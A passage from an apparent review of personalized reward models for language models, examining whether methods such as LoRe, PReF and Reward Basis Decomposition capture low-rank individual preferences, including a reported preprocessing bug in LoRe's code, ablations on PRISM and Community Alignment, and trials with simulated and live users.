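where ρ is the correlation between the predicted reward difference and the noisy one that decides the person's choice. Suppose that the shared reward captures everything people have in common and that LoRe captures all their individual deviations as well. An increase from 61% to 71% then means that the deviations carry about 70% of the variance in people's reward differences. LoRe would have to learn all of that from four choices per person. On TL;DR, the step from 64.3% to 66.7% requires the deviations to carry about 25%, and there each new user supplied 50 choices.

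The small amount of data is a second reason for doubt. The 643 seen users supplied about 2,470 comparisons, fewer than the 4,096 numbers in a single basis reward. Under the earlier rule of thumb, each basis reward adds (4,096 + 643)/2,470, or about 1.9, to an error that would be 1 without personalization. The rule overestimates the added error when a few features carry most of the information or when the fitting procedure keeps the weights small. Even so, it gives no reason to expect a large gain from this much data.

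Bose and colleagues also found that LoRe's accuracy on unseen users rose steadily as those users supplied more comparisons, while PAL's changed less. We would expect this if the weights captured individual tastes, but also if one basis reward could distinguish the right answer in some illegitimate way, because each further comparison from an unseen user would shift more weight onto that reward.

### The formatting error

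Eldagla and colleagues later reported that LoRe's released code contained such a shortcut. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list. When it converted the list to text for the reward model, it kept the brackets and quotation marks. A chosen response might read `Try the soup`, while the rejected one read `['Try the stew']`.

A model can then get every pair right by scoring the response without brackets higher, regardless of what the responses are about or who is choosing. Testing on held-out comparisons doesn't reveal the problem, because they contain the same brackets. Testing on unseen users doesn't reveal it either, because the shortcut works equally well for everyone. Eldagla and colleagues found that all the basis rewards converged on the one direction in feature space that encodes the formatting.

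When they ran LoRe with the released preprocessing, its held-out accuracy was about 98%. After they formatted both responses in the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%, the same as the pretrained reward model that LoRe is supposed to improve on. They also discarded 151 of 12,999 conversational turns that had no rejected response and had been entered in the data as an empty pair of brackets. They don't name the dataset, but it is almost certainly PRISM, where their pretrained model scores 59%, compared with 64% on Community Alignment.

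The 98% accuracy comes from Eldagla and colleagues' run of the code; Bose and colleagues published 71.0%. Eldagla and colleagues say the preprocessing error affected the published figures too, citing private correspondence with Bose and colleagues. No public correction or revised results appear to have followed.

It is unclear how the error affected the published table. A shared reward fitted to the same features could have used the brackets as easily as LoRe, so it should also have scored near 98%. In the LoRe paper it scored 61% to 64%, close to the 63% that Eldagla and colleagues obtained for a shared direction on clean PRISM data. The published results therefore can't have come from simply running every method on the faulty data. Without a rerun of the original experiment, we can't tell how much of the ten-point lead was real. Eldagla and colleagues give no corrected accuracy for LoRe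 on unseen users, so the LoRe paper's most important claim has not been reliably measured or directly refuted.

The TL;DR results may be sound. Each comparison in that experiment is between two summaries, so there was no obvious reason for the code to store one of them as a list. But Eldagla and colleagues didn't rerun the experiment.

They also found a fault in the code meant to extract the vector that Skywork uses to turn its features into a score. The code loaded the model without its scoring layer and took one column of an internal matrix instead. Anyone using it to compare LoRe with the pretrained model would therefore have compared LoRe with a nearly arbitrary direction. This fault probably didn't affect the published table, where Skywork's accuracy on PRISM is close to the 59% that Eldagla and colleagues measured with the correct vector.

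### Accuracy against rank on clean data

LoRe has a better chance of working on Community Alignment than on PRISM because each annotator made more comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues fitted LoRe with 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 basis rewards to about 27,000 comparisons from 200 English-speaking annotators, who made a median of 225 comparisons each. The pretrained model's accuracy on the held-out comparisons was 64.0%.

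LoRe scored 0.4 points below the pretrained model with one basis reward, and 3.2 points below on average with five or more. This comparison is more informative than any of the published gains, because LoRe with one basis reward is a shared reward, and the features, data and fitting procedure stay the same as the number of basis rewards rises. On these data, then, allowing people to differ made LoRe's predictions about three points worse. The cross-validation in the original paper could not have shown this, since it included no model with fewer than two basis rewards.

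The cause was overfitting. LoRe predicted 99.5% of the comparisons it was fitted to but only 61% of the held-out ones. By the rule of thumb, each basis reward adds about 0.16 to the error here, so a dimension is worth including only if it accounts for at least 16% of people's deviations, or at least 64% with the noise constant of 4.

The comparison is a little unfair to LoRe. The released code can penalize basis rewards for departing from Skywork's reward, but Eldagla and colleagues switched this penalty off, which reproduces the published objective. They call this the most favourable setting for LoRe, which is hard to reconcile with the result, because the penalty would have pulled LoRe towards Skywork's more accurate model. Their own model, which has a tuned penalty, scored three points above Skywork's pretrained model, though its advantage came from the shared direction and not from individual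 deviations.

So the falling curve shows that LoRe, fitted without a penalty, can't find low-dimensional differences among these 200 people with this much data, though such differences may still exist.

Two methods from 2026 use related ideas. Variational Reward Factorization replaces LoRe's fixed estimate of a new user's weights with a probability distribution. Meta Reward Modeling uses meta-learning to find a starting point from which the model can adapt quickly to each new user. Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun either method, and it is unknown whether either used the faulty preprocessing. The fault would affect both the new methods' own results and any LoRe baseline. If a paper compares its method with the published 71.0%, or runs LoRe's code unchanged, the comparison on PRISM is meaningless.

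A quick check is to test a rule that always picks the response without an opening bracket. The rule should be right about half the time. If it is right nearly every time, the bracket reveals the answer.

### What a gain over one shared reward shows about rank

Even a clean gain in accuracy would not show how many dimensions people's differences have, because the accuracy formula in the discussion of PRISM depends on how much of the variance the model captures, not on how many dimensions it uses. The gain could be 2.4 points whether people differ only in their taste for brevity or along fifty dimensions, as long as the model learns the same amount about each person. Learning that much would take far more data with fifty dimensions, so a gain from short records is weak evidence that a few dimensions matter, provided that the model was small and the shared reward was fitted equally well.

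A curve of accuracy against rank would address both conditions. It should start at rank 1 with identical weights, so that the first point is a shared reward fitted in the same way as the rest, and it should end with a separate reward function for each person. The strength of the penalty should be tuned at every rank, or the curve will mix up the number of dimensions with the amount of overfitting. The possible shapes mean different things:

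| As rank rises, held-out accuracy | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| stays level | the model finds no individual differences that help it predict |
| rises, then levels off | a few dimensions carry most of what these data can reveal |
| keeps rising up to separate rewards | people share little structure |
| falls from the start | overfitting outweighs any real differences |

LoRe's corrected curve on Community Alignment has the last shape. Its curve on Eldagla and colleagues' synthetic users, who were designed to differ, has the second shape. Accuracy on these users was 51% with one basis reward and 89% with two, and it stopped improving at about four.

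Those synthetic users had tastes built from ten qualities, some of which overlapped, yet four basis rewards were enough to predict nearly all of the choices that could be predicted from the data. The point where a curve levels off should therefore be treated as a lower bound on the number of qualities. Repeating the fit with more comparisons per person would show whether the curve leveled off because the data were limited.

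Accuracy can also miss differences between people. Suppose the shared reward difference on a pair of responses is 1, and two people deviate from it by 0.5 in opposite directions. One chooses the first response 62% of the time and the other 82% of the time. Both usually choose it, so knowing who is asking doesn't change the prediction, and the accuracy curve stays flat. It would improve the average log-probability that the model assigns to people's actual choices. But accounting for differences in how carefully people choose would improve that too, so a rise in log-probability without a rise in accuracy is not yet evidence that people want different responses.

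## Tests that separate shared preferences from individual ones

A personalized reward model can beat a shared one without learning anything about individuals, for instance because the way it is fitted reduces overfitting. To rule this out, researchers can fit a single model with a shared part and a personal part, then delete the personal part and measure accuracy again. When Eldagla and colleagues did this with the Community Alignment dataset in November 2026, accuracy didn't change. Other teams, however, have found that knowing who is answering helps predict people's ratings and opinions.

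### Splitting each person's weights

In Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, person i's weights are the sum of a shared term w̄ and a personal term δᵢ. With features e(x, y) as in LoRe and the basis rewards as the columns of V, the reward is

rᵢ(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δᵢ).

Vw̄ is then the shared direction and Vδᵢ is person i's individual deviation. The method fits both at once, with separate penalties on the size of the shared direction and the average size of the deviations, so it can shrink one without shrinking the other. Eldagla and colleagues chose the penalty strengths on validation data. For the deviations they chose 10, the strongest setting on their grid, though accuracy differed by only about 0.001 between settings.

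Reward Basis Decomposition's weights can be negative, unlike LoRe's, so a single basis reward v produces every positive and negative multiple of v. With non-negative weights, this takes two basis rewards, v and −v, because a·v + b·(−v) = (a − b)·v. LoRe's weights must also sum to one, which limits the size of the multiple but not its sign. On synthetic users with preset preferences, Reward Basis Decomposition did as well with one basis reward as LoRe with two.

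### Removing the personal terms

For Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues used the same 200 annotators (a median of 225 comparisons each) and numbers of basis rewards as in their test of LoRe. They ran each fit with five random seeds and took all features from the frozen Skywork model, with the formatting error corrected.

The full model predicted about 67% of held-out choices, 3.0 percentage points more than Skywork's own reward. Setting every personal deviation δᵢ to zero changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 points, so the whole improvement came from the shared direction. A half-point gain from the deviations would probably have been visible. By the accuracy formula used earlier for LoRe, a gain of that size would require the fitted deviations to account for about 5% of the variance in predicted reward differences, so they probably account for less.

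The penalty might have suppressed real differences, so Eldagla and colleagues varied its strength from 0 to 16. Even without it, the personal terms contributed −0.0012 ± 0.0024. Nor did these terms improve predictions for the 141 annotators with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250. With a single basis reward, a person whose total weight is negative gets the opposite prediction on every pair. This happened in only 13 of 1,000 individual fits, so there was no sizeable group whose preferences were simply the opposite of everyone else's.

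PRISM has more people, 1,029, but far fewer comparisons from each, with a median of 15 held-out pairs per person. The shared direction again beat Skywork, by 63.3% to 59.0% in one split of the data. A direction fitted to a participant's own choices predicted that person's held-out choices no better than one fitted to another participant's.

To test new users, Eldagla and colleagues fitted the basis and shared weights to 140 Community Alignment annotators, froze both, and learned only δᵢ for each of 60 others. The table shows held-out accuracy in percent. The base reward model scored 63.8%.

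| Comparisons from the new user | Shared direction only | With personal weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Personal weights never helped, even though low-rank models are expected to help most in this situation. But the test depends on the quality of the frozen basis. If the 140 annotators' fitted deviations were close to zero, their choices determined little of the basis beyond the shared direction, and the new users had no useful dimensions to weight. The diversity condition is meant to rule out this case.

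### How widely people share the shared direction

Eldagla and colleagues also split 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The direction fitted to the first half predicted the second half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the direction fitted to that second half, so the two groups share the preferences it captures. Word count alone predicted 50.8% of choices, so these preferences are not simply a taste for longer or shorter answers.

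The direction transfers less well between datasets. On one split of Community Alignment, the direction fitted to PRISM scored 59.8%, compared with 63.6% for Skywork and 70.5% for the direction fitted to Community Alignment. The two datasets differ in their participants, their prompts and how their responses were generated, and any of these could explain the result. "Shared" here means shared within a dataset, and some of the 3-point gain may reflect features specific to that dataset's responses.

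### Whether the method could have found differences

A null result means little if the method cannot detect real differences, so Eldagla and colleagues ran two *positive controls*, which are tests on data with a known effect added.

For the first, they created 60 synthetic users, each of whom liked some of ten qualities and disliked others. The users made 240 comparisons each on average, roughly as many as the Community Alignment annotators, and disagreed about which response was better on 37% of the distinct pairs. For the second, they kept PRISM's real response pairs but altered their features so that two groups of people had opposite preferences along one direction, with 15 comparisons per person.

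| Held-out accuracy | One direction for everyone | Each person's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic users | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM, nothing planted | 57% | 54% |
| PRISM, opposite preferences planted | 57% | 88% |

On the synthetic users, a person's own direction beat another person's by about 40 points, averaged over four seeds. On PRISM, planting the preferences raised the full model's accuracy from 54% to 83%, so 15 comparisons per person can be enough to detect a split of this kind. The 54% is well below the shared direction's 63% on the unaltered data, so the control did not exactly reproduce the conditions of the main experiment.

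Both planted effects were very strong. The synthetic users never made mistakes, and Eldagla and colleagues discarded pairs on which a user was close to indifferent. In the PRISM control, the planted difference was half as long as the typical difference between the features of two responses. If real differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 features, the difference along any one direction would be about 1/64 of that typical length, and the planted difference would be about 32 times as large. Making the planted difference eight times stronger did not raise accuracy further. Eldagla and colleagues report no results for strengths between zero and this one, so the weakest preference the test can detect is unknown.

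Even when the synthetic users differed this sharply, the method matched only about half of them to their own planted direction instead of another user's. It was less reliable at telling users apart than at predicting their choices.

### What the null result leaves open

The null result doesn't establish that people agree, partly because Skywork's features, like those that worried Barreto and colleagues, come from pooled preferences. A quality that some people like and others dislike to the same extent has no effect on the average reward, so training on pooled data does little to make a model represent it. The positive controls cannot detect this problem because Eldagla and colleagues defined the planted tastes in terms of Skywork's features.

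People's preferences may also depend on the topic. Suppose one person wants short answers about cooking and long ones about medicine, and another wants the reverse. Averaged over topics, neither person prefers short or long answers. A linear reward can represent their preferences only if it has separate features for brevity in cooking answers and brevity in medical answers. Similarly, it can represent a preference for medium-length answers only if some feature rises and then falls with length.

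Average accuracy can also obscure large gains for a few annotators. If 2 of the 200 annotators gained 20 points each from their personal terms and the rest gained nothing, overall accuracy would rise by 0.2 points, about the size of the noise.

The result also doesn't show that people's differences have high rank, because estimating low-rank differences can add more error than it removes. With these data and the noise constant for choices, the rule of thumb is that estimating each dimension adds 0.64 in error. If the annotators' deviations had a total size of 1, spread evenly over exactly five dimensions, estimating each dimension could remove at most 0.2. Yet a typical deviation would move the chance of a choice from 50% to 73%, so personalization would help these people a lot if we knew their weights. The rule is crude and probably overstates the added error for a model with a tuned penalty.

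The experiment rules out large, simple divisions that are linear in Skywork's features, such as a split between two groups with firmly opposed tastes. It is also evidence against claims that current low-rank models learn useful individual preferences in these two datasets.

### Personal and shared models on other human comparisons

Two earlier comparisons had given similar results with different models. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also used human data from the five most active TL;DR annotators. It compared a shared reward model, a separate model for each annotator, and several kinds of personalized model, all fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B. All performed about equally well, except for a method that put a person's earlier choices into the prompt, which did little better than guessing. Large differences between methods, up to 36%, appeared only with simulated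 users who strongly disagreed. Fine-tuning changed the models' internal features, so frozen features cannot explain the lack of a gain on TL;DR.

Dong and colleagues explain the result with *room for personalization*, their term for the gap between a shared model's accuracy and the consistency of people's own choices. On TL;DR, the majority's choice matches each annotator's in 81% to 87% of cases. This overstates agreement because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people choosing at random would each match their majority 69% of the time. Even so, Liu and colleagues' best result for these annotators was about 75%, so a shared model could probably still improve by learning what the majority prefers.

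The other end of the gap is people's consistency, which is unknown for TL;DR. In the small study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated their judgements after three days and seemed more consistent when their preference was strong. They chose the same side again in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had first called a response "much better", but in only 17 of 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". If people are equally consistent on all pairs within each group, perfect knowledge of their rewards would predict about 85% of the strong choices and 71% of the weak ones. Personalization may therefore have more room to improve predictions on pairs that people feel strongly about, though with so few cases the difference could be chance.

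*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) used a larger sample of 723 participants from PRISM and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous language models. The study selected questions that seemed to call for a personal answer and pairs of answers on which five language-model judges disagreed. This selection should favour personalization. In the paper's method, a language model infers a short description of each person, a *persona*, from that person's choices. The persona and some of the choices then go into the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent for models based on Llama 3.3 70B.

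| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, no personal information | 56.7 | 54.4 |
| Same judge with personas and example choices | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Group Preference Optimization | 58.1 | 55.7 |
| Shared reward model | 71.5 | 63.5 |
| Shared reward model with personas | 72.2 | 64.0 |

Group Preference Optimization, which predicts a person's choices from a few earlier ones, performed clearly worse than the shared reward model. So did PAL and Variational Preference Learning, which the team tested with smaller language models. The comparison was uneven because the shared model was trained on the full, unfiltered datasets. Adding personas to the shared model raised accuracy by about half a point in this comparison and lowered it in some other configurations, but no change exceeded the margin of error.

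The judges, by contrast, improved by 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.6 on PRISM, and on Chatbot Arena each further example of a person's choices added about 0.8 points. This gain is useful for a developer who cannot train a reward model. But an untrained judge can learn both what that person likes and what the website's users like in general. A fine-tuned reward model has already learned the general preferences, and it gained almost nothing. Separating these effects would require giving the judge another person's choices.

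### The trouble with swapping people

Swapping in another person's history or model is a common test of personalization, but it tends to exaggerate the benefit. In pair 3 of the three-person example, Ben picks the first response 88% of the time and Cleo 12%. A model of Ben's preferences predicts 88% of Ben's choices, a shared model 50% and Cleo's model 12%. Ben's model beats Cleo's by 76 points, but personalization gains only 38 points over the shared model. The other 38 points arise because Cleo's model predicts Ben's choices worse than the shared model does.

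*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on a task that involves no preferences. The task was to assign news articles to one of 15 categories, using six earlier articles linked to the same user. Accuracy was 79.4% with the user's own history and 69.2% with a random user's, a gap of 10.1 points. A model trained without any history scored 77.1%, so the user's own history improved accuracy by only 2.3 points.

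Most of the gap came from topics. When the researchers replaced the articles in each history with their category labels, the difference between using a user's own history and a random one was still 8.7 points. Using a similar user's history, rather than a random user's, in place of the user's own lowered the score by 3.2 points for users the model had seen in training and by 0.65 points for unseen users (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2). The model may therefore have partly learned to recognize the users in its training data.

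Romanova and colleagues also checked whether a few people account for most of the effect. In one model, the top tenth of users seemed to account for about half of it, but simulated data in which everyone benefited equally were almost as uneven (a Gini coefficient of 0.758, compared with 0.761 in the real data). Studies looking for a minority who gain from personalization need a similar check, because with few test cases per person, some people will seem to gain a lot by chance.

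These findings strengthen the null result on PRISM, where a direction fitted to someone else predicted a person's choices about as well as that person's own direction did. Participants wrote their own prompts, so the other person's direction was also fitted to different topics, which should have made its predictions worse.

Ryan and colleagues tested whether personas inferred from PRISM participants' choices and conversations were specific to each person by swapping them between people. Participants had stated in a sentence or two what they wanted from a language model, and GPT-4o mini judged whether these statements matched the personas. With personas from the largest Llama model, it found a strong match in 56.1% of cases when both came from the same person, and in 46% to 47% when they came from different people. So people's choices and conversations reveal something about what they say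 they want. Some of the difference could again come from topics, if personas mention the subjects that people asked about.

### Gains in predicting ratings and opinions

The clearest evidence that individual information helps comes from tasks where people rate one item at a time. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to predict a person's ratings with and without some of that person's earlier ratings in the prompt. They tested it on people who were not in the training data. This avoids the problems with swapping because the baseline is a model trained to work without personal information.

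Earlier ratings improved both accuracy and log-probability on all four large datasets (p < 0.001 in each case). Three of these contain people's judgements: a political opinion survey with about 10,000 respondents, hate-speech labels from 864 annotators, and DICES, which has safety ratings from 160 annotators. In the fourth, ValuePrism, each "rater" is a value or a right, not a person. The improvement was weaker and less certain on PRISM, where the test used only about 8,000 first-turn comparisons.

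They also measured how well a few groups can stand in for individuals. A language model wrote a *value profile* of each person, a short description of the values behind that person's ratings. An algorithm then picked two, four or eight profiles and assigned everyone to the one that best predicted their ratings. Two profiles retained 60% of the usable information from people's earlier ratings on DICES and 51% on the opinion survey. Eight profiles did roughly as well as giving each person their own.

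If everyone in a group gave the same ratings, two groups would differ along one dimension, and eight groups would differ along at most seven. These results are therefore the best evidence here that a few dimensions can account for most of what is predictable about people. On the survey, the two groups largely followed political ideology, and on DICES they differed mainly in how sensitive they were to toxic language. The hate-speech labels and ValuePrism were harder to summarize, with groups retaining at least 20% of the information. Sorensen and colleagues say they cannot easily tell whether these two datasets have more dimensions or the algorithm missed the best groups.

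In a larger set of tasks, predictions also improved for annotators seen in training. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators, who judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. Adding an annotator's ID number to the input clearly improved predictions for new texts in all five tasks, and helped most where annotators disagreed. The ID didn't help with annotators who were not in the training data, as one would expect of an arbitrary number.

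Age, gender, race and education also improved predictions a little for annotators the model had seen in training, but not for unseen ones. The improvement was concentrated among people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, which suggests that the model used the traits as a substitute for the annotator's ID. This counts against methods like that of Lee and colleagues, which assign the same reward function to people with the same traits, at least if the traits are demographic.

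Some of what these models learn about raters would not help predict comparisons. If one person rates everything ten points higher than another, knowing this improves predictions of their ratings, but the difference cancels out when each of them compares two responses. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used data from PRISM, where participants scored responses on a 100-point scale, and corrected a shared reward model's predictions with an offset and a slope for each of 1,394 people. The correction reduced the typical error in predicted scores by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.34% because the correction did not change the order of the responses.

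Most of that improvement came from the offsets. Raj found that much of it remained after shuffling the reward model's scores, when only people's average ratings could contribute. The difference in sensitivity between the two groups on DICES may partly reflect such offsets. Differences in political opinion are harder to explain this way, because a liberal and a conservative give different answers to the same question, not just higher or lower scores.

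### How much of people's taste is individual

Psychologists have measured individual taste directly by having people rate the same items twice. They divide the variation in ratings into four parts: differences between items that people agree on, differences in people's average ratings, the interaction between person and item (different people like different things), and inconsistency between a person's two ratings of the same item. Differences in average ratings may reflect only how people use the scale, so *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* counts only the interaction as individual.

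Individual taste often explains more of the variation in preferences than shared taste does. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports that individual taste accounted for between 59% and 75% of the stable variation in liking, depending on the style of singing or speech. *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* reports that studies of aesthetic judgements commonly find an individual share of at least half.

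How much of people's judgment is shared depends on what they are judging. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how masculine or feminine unfamiliar faces looked correlated at 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and at 0.79 with other people's. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a shared portion of about 91%. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, so only about 60% was shared. Judging whether an answer is correct is probably more like rating masculinity, while judging whether it is funny or has a pleasant tone is probably more like rating dominance. A preference dataset made up mostly of factual questions could therefore show little individual variation even if the same people would disagree about jokes.

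People in these studies were also often inconsistent. For voices, the average correlation between a person's first and second ratings was only 0.49. Individual preferences can therefore account for a large share of the stable variation in ratings but only a modest share of all the variation a model has to predict.

These percentages don't measure how many dimensions private taste has. A figure of 75% could come from listeners differing on a single dimension, such as whether they like high or low voices, or from each listener having separate associations with each voice.

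## Studies with simulated users and trials with live ones

Much of the published support for low-rank reward models comes from simulated users, who are inexpensive, can judge any number of pairs and have preferences known in advance. But researchers often build these users by combining a few components, which gives the simulated population low-rank preferences even if real people's preferences are not low-rank. Trials with live users avoid this problem, but so far they have tested whether personalization helps, not how many dimensions it needs.

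### Users mixed from ten reward models

*PersonalLLM* (2024), the benchmark on which Lee and colleagues tested their method, has 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, and ten reward models score every response. A simulated user is a set of ten non-negative weights that sum to one, and the user's reward for a response is the weighted sum of its ten scores. The reward matrix therefore has rank at most 10 for any number of users, and users' deviations from the average have at most nine dimensions.

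The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random proportions. The smaller its parameter α, the more concentrated each user's weights tend to be. The sum of a user's squared weights measures this concentration, and ranges from 0.1 when all ten reward models count equally to 1 when only one counts. The sum averages 0.55 at α = 0.1, 0.92 at α = 0.01 and 0.99 at α = 0.001. *PersonalLLM* reports that users already cluster very tightly around the ten reward models at α = 0.01. Bose and colleagues used α = 0.001 in the most diverse of their three settings, so their 1,000 training users were in effect ten types of user, with about 100 of each.

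LoRe received 45 comparisons from each seen user and nine from each of 1,000 unseen users. The table shows held-out accuracy on the unseen users, in percent.

| | α = 0.001 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, not refitted | 76.1 | 77.8 | 83.7 |
| One shared reward | 86.4 | 87.2 | 93.1 |
| Variational Preference Learning | 86.5 | 84.1 | 92.8 |
| PAL | 86.5 | 87.1 | 91.8 |
| LoRe | 93.3 | 93.6 | 96.1 |

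LoRe's lead of 6.9 points in the most diverse setting shows that it can recover a low-rank structure when one is known to exist. That isn't trivial, because LoRe had to approximate ten other reward models with linear functions of Skywork's features and then estimate each new user's preferences from nine choices. But the choices were unusually clear, because each comparison paired a user's highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and the users never made mistakes.

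In the most diverse setting in the table, PAL and Variational Preference Learning gained essentially nothing over the shared reward, even though these users were designed to differ, and along at most nine dimensions. If either method fails to beat a shared reward on human data, that is therefore poor evidence that people lack low-dimensional differences, because the method may be at fault.

Researchers still use such populations. The experiments in *PAFO* (2026) include 100 users with Dirichlet weights on the same ten reward models, and 500 users who each belong to one of five preference types. If users of the same type have the same rewards, the rewards of those 500 users have a rank of at most five.

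### Learning basis rewards from a full table

Shenfeld and colleagues simulated users in a different way to test their method, PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization). Each of the seven attributes in their Attributes dataset has two opposite traits. The attributes are length (verbose or concise), formality, humour, elicitation (engaging or unengaging), politeness, enthusiasm and confidence. Each user likes one trait from each of two attributes. The 21 possible pairs of attributes, with four combinations of traits each, give 84 users. GPT-4o simulated each user from an instruction naming the two traits, and judged the same 100 pairs of responses for every user.

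If GPT-4o added up each user's two preferences and treated opposite traits as exact negatives, the users' deviations would have seven dimensions. GPT-4o may not be that consistent, so the rank has no strict limit, but the users differ by design on only seven attributes. The design also meets the diversity condition as well as any population can, because each attribute matters to 24 users, 12 in each direction. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted eight basis rewards to these data, enough for seven attributes and a shared direction.

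PReF learns the basis in two stages, because fitting the basis rewards and the user weights together from a random start is unreliable. The predictions depend on the product of the two, and the search can settle on many different poor solutions. PReF therefore starts with a singular value decomposition of the table of choices A, which has a row for each user and a column for each pair:

A ≈ U Σ Vᵀ, W = U Σ^½, Φ = Σ^½ Vᵀ.

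W holds the initial user weights and Φ the initial basis-reward differences for every pair. PReF trains a small language model, Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters, to predict Φ from the text of the responses, so that it can also compute basis rewards for responses outside the table. W and Φ are only a starting point, because a table of choices distorts the spectrum of the rewards. PReF then adjusts the language model and the user weights together to maximize the probability of the recorded choices, with a penalty on large weights. Results varied much more between training runs without the decomposition or the penalty.

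For a new user, PReF freezes the basis and chooses its questions one at a time. It keeps a matrix H that records how much the answers so far reveal about each direction in the space of weights:

H = Σ σ′(w·φₛ) φₛ φₛᵀ + βI.

Here φₛ is the difference in basis rewards between the two members of the pair in question s, w is the current estimate of the user's weights, σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve and β is the strength of the penalty. The next question uses the pair with the largest φᵀH⁻¹φ. If every pair so far differed in length but not in humour, H is large in the direction of length and small in the direction of humour, so the next pair should differ in humour. It took more than 40 randomly chosen questions to match the result of 15 chosen by this rule.

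On the simulated users, PReF needed only about five answers to predict choices better than a standard shared reward model. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data as PReF to perform equally well. Shenfeld and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the main axes of the learned basis, and got labels such as informal versus formal and concise versus elaborate. They had built these attributes into the data, so the labels confirm that PReF can recover preferences that were put there by design.

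### Six dimensions in relabelled data

Shenfeld and colleagues then applied PReF to PRISM and found that prediction improved little beyond six basis rewards. The spectrum of the choice matrix also had an elbow at about six. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of rank in the literature on personalized rewards, but GPT-4o made the choices.

The human choices in PRISM were unsuitable because no two participants judged the same pair. Shenfeld and colleagues kept the profiles of the 1,500 participants and selected 2,262 controversial prompts. For each prompt, they took a response from the dataset and had another language model revise it to suit a randomly chosen participant. They then had GPT-4o predict, from the profiles of 50 participants per pair, which response each would prefer. This produced about 110,000 simulated choices, which fill about 3% of the full table of participants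 and pairs.

Several features of this procedure affect the number of dimensions. The profiles contain demographic details, a short statement of values, a description of the ideal assistant and ratings of the importance of eight qualities, such as creativity and factuality. Simulated participants can differ only in ways that GPT-4o infers from these profiles. GPT-4o was also instructed to disregard which response was better in general, which would shrink the shared direction and enlarge the differences between users.

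The bend may also reflect the amount of data. With 1,500 users, 2,262 pairs and 3% of the cells filled, a pattern has to explain roughly 2% of the variation in the answers to stand out from noise. Weaker dimensions would be lost in the tail of the spectrum even if they were real. The accuracy curve has a similar limitation, because Shenfeld and colleagues fitted each user's weights to 40 choices, and more basis rewards might improve accuracy if there were more choices per user. The published algorithm also doesn't subtract the average before the decomposition, so one of the six dimensions may describe what the simulated users have in common.

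### Twenty-eight volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdocs in science and technology at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer judged 30 pairs of responses. PReF chose the first 15 pairs to learn the volunteer's weights, using the basis it had learned from the Attributes users. Each of the other 15 pairs contained a GPT-4o response and a personalized version of it. To make that version, GPT-4o revised its response many times in randomly chosen styles, and PReF picked the revision with the highest predicted reward for the volunteer. The volunteers didn't know that the two halves had different purposes.

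Volunteers chose the personalized response 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. The interval is about twice as wide as it would be for 420 independent choices, presumably because some volunteers chose the personalized response nearly every time while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the seven attributes may not include anything the indifferent volunteers cared about.

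The result shows that these volunteers liked the revised responses, but not that they liked them because the revisions matched their individual tastes. Suppose that nearly all the volunteers preferred confident, concise answers. PReF would learn this from each of them separately, pick revisions in that style and win most of the comparisons, but using the same style for everyone without learning individual preferences would have worked just as well. Writing both responses as a single paragraph and basing the revision on the original removes some differences between them, but the two could still differ in how confident and concise they are.

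A third response, chosen with the volunteers' average weights, would distinguish the effect of personal fit from that of a generally liked style. Using another volunteer's weights instead would exaggerate the benefit of personalization.

### Personalized and pooled models in a blind trial

*PRISM-X* makes a comparison of this kind with many more people. In September 2025, about two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants born in 52 countries returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which:

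- a base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct
- a *pooled* model, which the researchers fine-tuned from the base model on everyone's PRISM choices
- a *personalized* model, which they fine-tuned on the same choices, labelled by participant
- a *prompted* model, which received a description of the participant in its instructions.

The personalized model represents each user with ten learned vectors placed before the prompt. These vectors are a weighted mix of ten sets shared by all users, with weights learned for each participant. The method therefore describes people in a low-dimensional way, but their rewards may not be low-dimensional, because the language model can respond non-linearly to the vectors.

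Each participant held conversations in four settings: any topic they chose, something related to their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. They typed one opening message, chose the best of four responses, continued talking to all four models for at least two minutes, and then ranked and rated them. The table shows differences in points on a 100-point scale.

| | Chosen after first response | Chance of outranking base model | Rating relative to base | "Knows my preferences" relative to base |
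|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | 59% | +5.8 | +7.0 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 58% | +4.3 | +5.5 |
| Base | 22.0% | | | |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 43% | −3.6 | −3.9 |

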